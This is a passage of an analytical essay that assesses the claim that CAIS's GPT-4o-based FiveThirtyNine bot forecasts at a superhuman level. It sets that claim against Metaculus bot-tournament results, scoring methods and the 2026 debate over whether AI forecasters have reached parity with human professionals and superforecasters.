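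This reconstruction is rough and the 18 answers are a guess, but it shows that both results could have been reported honestly, even without any leakage through the searches. If there was leakage, the bot's true gap to the crowd was probably even larger than Halawi found. Running the bot on the original 177 questions without search results would have been a simple way to check what GPT-4o already knew, but nobody seems to have published such a test.

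### How CAIS responded

Hendrycks defended the word "superhuman" and apparently also suggested judging the work by its impact. The physicist who had tried the public website objected that CAIS first had to show that the bot worked.

CAIS edited its announcement. An early reader quoted in *AI forecasting bots incoming* found the Israel–Iran passage so unclear that they asked whether all 177 questions were about Israel attacking Iran. The current version makes clear that the attack question was one example, but adds the incorrect statement that the attack did not occur. It still calls FiveThirtyNine "a superhuman AI forecasting bot", and CAIS doesn't seem to have retracted or weakened the main claim.

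On Manifold, people bet on whether anyone would find "substantive issues" with the claim before 2025. They bet a lot of play money by the site's standards, and the odds soon strongly favored yes. The odds fairly reflect what forecasting enthusiasts thought in September 2024, but "substantive issues" could mean anything from the one-sided scaling to a worthless test.

To settle the matter, a member of Metaculus's staff invited Hendrycks to enter the bot in Metaculus's tournament, where every question was still open. Metaculus would pay to run it.

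## How have forecasting bots done on unresolved questions since?

There seems to be no record that CAIS accepted the invitation. The Metaculus employee who invited it doubted that a single-prompt bot could compete, but hoped to be proved wrong. FiveThirtyNine isn't among the entrants named in Metaculus's tournament reports, although it could have entered under another name. Nobody appears to have published a live test of it larger than the ten forecasts on the Effective Altruism Forum. CAIS said at launch that it would keep the bot online "for now", and it is unclear whether the website still runs.

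Since 2024, Metaculus has run its own simple bot on open questions. The bot was built on GPT-4o, as FiveThirtyNine was, and its results are the closest substitute for the missing test.

### How the tournament works

Metaculus's first bot tournament was under way when CAIS released FiveThirtyNine. Nobody knows the answers to the tournament's questions when the bots make their forecasts, so the bots can search the whole internet without a date filter. Metaculus calls this method "guaranteed leak-proof".

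Bots could still copy people's forecasts, so Metaculus hides them and keeps each question open only briefly. In early 2025, it released ten questions at a random hour every weekday and closed them at the end of the hour. This doesn't rule out copying altogether. Four of the ten prizewinners who answered a survey that season told Metaculus their bots looked up similar questions on Metaculus or prediction markets.

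Each season, Metaculus pays ten pro forecasters with strong track records to answer about 100 of the bots' questions in private. In spring 2026, Metaculus gave the pros three days for each question and the bots the last 90 minutes of that time. The bots therefore always had the latest news, while the pros could discuss the question and revise their forecasts.

Metaculus compares the two sides with a head-to-head score:

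100 × ln(bots' probability / pros' probability)

Both probabilities are the ones given to the outcome that occurred. If the bots forecast 70% and the pros 80%, the bots score 100 × ln(0.7/0.8), or −13, if the event happens and 100 × ln(0.3/0.2), or +41, if it doesn't. The average over all questions is zero when the two sides are equally accurate and negative when the pros are better. A peer score uses the same method to compare each forecaster with the average of the others.

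Like the Brier score, this is a proper score, but it penalizes confident mistakes much more heavily. A forecaster who gives 1% instead of 10% to something that then happens scores 230 points lower.

The two scales can be compared only roughly. Halawi's figures implied that FiveThirtyNine was typically about 23 percentage points away from the crowd. A bot whose forecasts were all 23 points too close to 50% would score between about −11 and −26 against a perfectly calibrated opponent, depending on the opponent's confidence.

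### Metaculus's GPT-4o bot

Metaculus's bot resembles FiveThirtyNine in most ways that matter. It gives GPT-4o a summary of recent news and prompts it once for a probability. The prompts differ, though. Metaculus tells GPT-4o that it is a professional forecaster interviewing for a job, and asks it to write down how much time is left, what will happen if nothing changes, and how each answer could come about. Metaculus also reminds it that the world usually changes slowly, which might have helped FiveThirtyNine in its ten live forecasts. On the other hand, FiveThirtyNine wrote its own search queries, and CAIS's Platt scaling might have helped it a little.

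In the third quarter of 2024, the GPT-4o bot came 4th out of 55 bots. Metaculus was surprised that a single prompt beat so many systems with multiple agents and chains of prompts. None of the bots came close to the professional forecasters, whose median forecast beat all 34 bots that had answered more than half of the shared questions, 31 of them by a statistically significant margin.

The bot then fell to 17th, and to 44th out of 45 in the first quarter of 2025. The drop mostly reflects improvement in the other bots, but that quarter Metaculus also entered the bot in the Quarterly Cup, a tournament for human forecasters, where it came 547th out of 617 and the community forecast came 3rd.

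The bot's 547th place makes it look worse than it was, because the cup ranks people by total peer score. Someone who answers only one question finishes near zero, ahead of anyone who answers all of them slightly worse than average. The bot's total was −119 over 42 questions, or about −3 per question if it answered them all. But the community forecast's total was 1,189, or about 28 per question. That gap of about 31 points per question is hard to reconcile with the claim that a GPT-4o bot matches the crowd.

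GPT-4o's training data was more than a year old by then, which would have hurt its accuracy. Metaculus's leaderboard partly avoids this problem because it counts only forecasts made within a year of the model's first forecast. It sets GPT-4o's score at 0. When GPT-5.2 was among the newest models listed, Metaculus's *Measuring the forecasting accuracy of AI* showed top scores of 36.0, apparently for the pros, and 22.4, apparently for the community forecast. If those labels are right, the simple GPT-4o bot trailed the crowd by about 22 points. This is within the range implied by Halawi's figures, although the leaderboard also includes questions with more than two possible answers.

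A better program could produce better forecasts with the same model. A hobbyist's bot that used only GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini came 8th in early 2025, while Metaculus's bot came 44th. The hobbyist's bot made 50 to 100 model calls per question and could choose which tools to use. FiveThirtyNine, with its two prompts and basic search, was much more like Metaculus's bot. Even so, the hobbyist's bot was on a team of ten that clearly lost to the professional forecasters.

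Researchers found something similar on ForecastBench, a separate live test that takes questions from prediction platforms and public data series. *A Dynamic Benchmark of AI Forecasting Capabilities* (2024) introduced the test around the time FiveThirtyNine came out. It reported that GPT-4o was about as accurate as the median forecast of surveyed members of the public, even though the researchers tried methods such as retrieving news articles to improve the models' forecasts.

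### The best bots against the pros

Metaculus also tests whether the best bots together can match the pros. It picks the top bots by their results on questions the pros didn't answer, so that a bot can't make the team through luck on the shared questions. It then compares the two teams' combined forecasts.

| Season | Bot team's score | 95% confidence interval | Bots' probability for the outcome, compared with the pros' |
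|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 | 11% lower |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 | 9% lower |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 | 16% lower |
| Q2 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 | 18% lower |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.9 to 2.4 | 1% lower |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.6 to 6.1 | 0.3% lower |

The last column shows the average score as a typical ratio, so "11% lower" means roughly 71% where the pros had 80%. The interval for summer 2026 is calculated from the published p-value.

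The bots' mistakes in 2024 were similar to FiveThirtyNine's. They overestimated how likely events were to happen. Events to which the bot team gave a 29% chance happened only 12% of the time. The bots' forecasts were also inconsistent with each other. For example, Metaculus asked for the chance that the total value of all cryptocurrencies would be above $1.5 trillion, and separately for the chance that it would be above $2 trillion and the chance that it would be between the two figures. The last two chances should add up to the first. On questions of this kind, the bot team's sum was 24% too high on average, and the pros' was 2% too high.

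Platt scaling can correct a tendency to overestimate how likely events are, but it can't make a forecaster better at telling which events will happen. The pros' average forecast was 36 percentage points higher for events that happened than for events that didn't. For the bots, the difference was 21 points.

Metaculus claimed in the headline of its next report that bots were closing the gap. Someone replying for Metaculus in the comments later agreed that this was "a bit dramatic", since the two scores, −11.3 and −8.9, are well within each other's margin of error. The gap then widened, partly because Metaculus added multiple-choice questions, which were very hard for the bots. On yes-or-no questions alone, the kind CAIS used, the bots scored −9.8 in the first quarter of 2025 and −14.8 in the second.

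The gap between bots and professional forecasters narrowed sharply in 2026. *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the bots' spring score against the pros was −1.25 overall and −2.5 on yes-or-no questions. The pros did better on 64% of the questions, but many of the bots' wins were by larger margins. Metaculus warned against calling this a tie, because 99 questions are too few to show that the true gap is zero. The summer result doesn't establish a tie either. The pros led by 0.26 points per question, but the interval allows a lead of about six points for either side (Wilson, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, 2026).

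The pros were also still ahead as individuals, although less so than before. Nine of the ten beat every bot in spring, and four did in summer.

People and bots also compete directly in the Metaculus Cup, formerly the Quarterly Cup. AFP reported in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026) that AI systems took the top two places in September 2026, the first time an AI had won. The winners must have been good forecasters, but the cup also rewards answering every question and updating often, which a program can do without getting tired. Metaculus had given the same reason for caution in early 2025, when a simple bot running on OpenAI's o1 model came 25th.

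Robert de Neufville wrote in 2025 that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters. Before the spring cup had finished, he wrote in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) that the models were now close. By then he had been working with Preseen, an AI forecasting company whose bot came third in the cup.

### The dispute over parity

In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (July 2026), Scott Alexander described meeting a start-up founder who said his AI had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, a prediction market. Alexander believed him and others who reported similar successes. FutureSearch, which had been skeptical of such claims in 2024, let Alexander try what he called its AI superforecaster. FutureSearch also claims to be beating the stock market.

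Trading profits at least come from questions that were open at the time. But people whose bots lost money are less likely to talk about it at a conference, and a bot can also make money by reacting to news faster than other traders.

ForecastBench, a test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, provided better evidence. In October 2025, superforecasters were still ahead, with a difficulty-adjusted Brier score of 0.081 against 0.101 for the best model, GPT-4.5, according to the institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?*. By July 2026, the institute could no longer find a statistically significant difference between superforecasters and several systems, including ones from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind. Its *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* also reported that Cassi's system was the first model to rank above the superforecasters'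 median on questions from prediction platforms.

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objected that the superforecasters had made their predictions in 2024. The company's Warren Hatch pointed out in *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting* that the newer models had answered none of the same questions. The comparison therefore depends on the institute's estimate of how hard each set of questions was.

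Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* added that the superforecasters had hardly updated their forecasts and had worked mostly alone, although they normally do better in teams. It also raised the problem of models copying market prices. ForecastBench had shown GPT-4.5 the current prices, and the model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with them. A system can get a very good score by copying prices without adding any information to them.

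Good Judgment has an obvious interest in the answer, but the institute agrees that its own comparison becomes less reliable with time, and planned to collect new superforecaster predictions in fall 2026. I think the Metaculus results are stronger evidence of near-parity, because the people and the bots answered the same questions at almost the same time. *Not So Fast* cites Metaculus for the opposite view, that the pros win "by a large margin". That was a fair description up to 2025, but not in either 2026 season. Hatch would presumably reply that Metaculus's pros are not superforecasters, a title Good Judgment gives only to people who pass its own selection. The Metaculus questions are also all short-term.

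### Newer models and the 2024 claim

Hendrycks's prediction that AI forecasters would soon take over most prediction markets looks much less far-fetched now than it did in 2024. But the bots that nearly matched the pros ran on much newer models, so their results can't confirm that a GPT-4o bot was as accurate as the crowd. In spring 2026, the ten highest-placed outside bot makers who answered Metaculus's survey all used GPT-5.2 or later, and nine used GPT-5.4.

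The best bots were also built differently. The spring winner ran several kinds of research in parallel and combined the forecasts from multiple runs. For the first time, none of Metaculus's own bots, which still used a simple search and a single prompt, reached the top ten. The best of them, running on GPT-5.1, came 18th out of 173.
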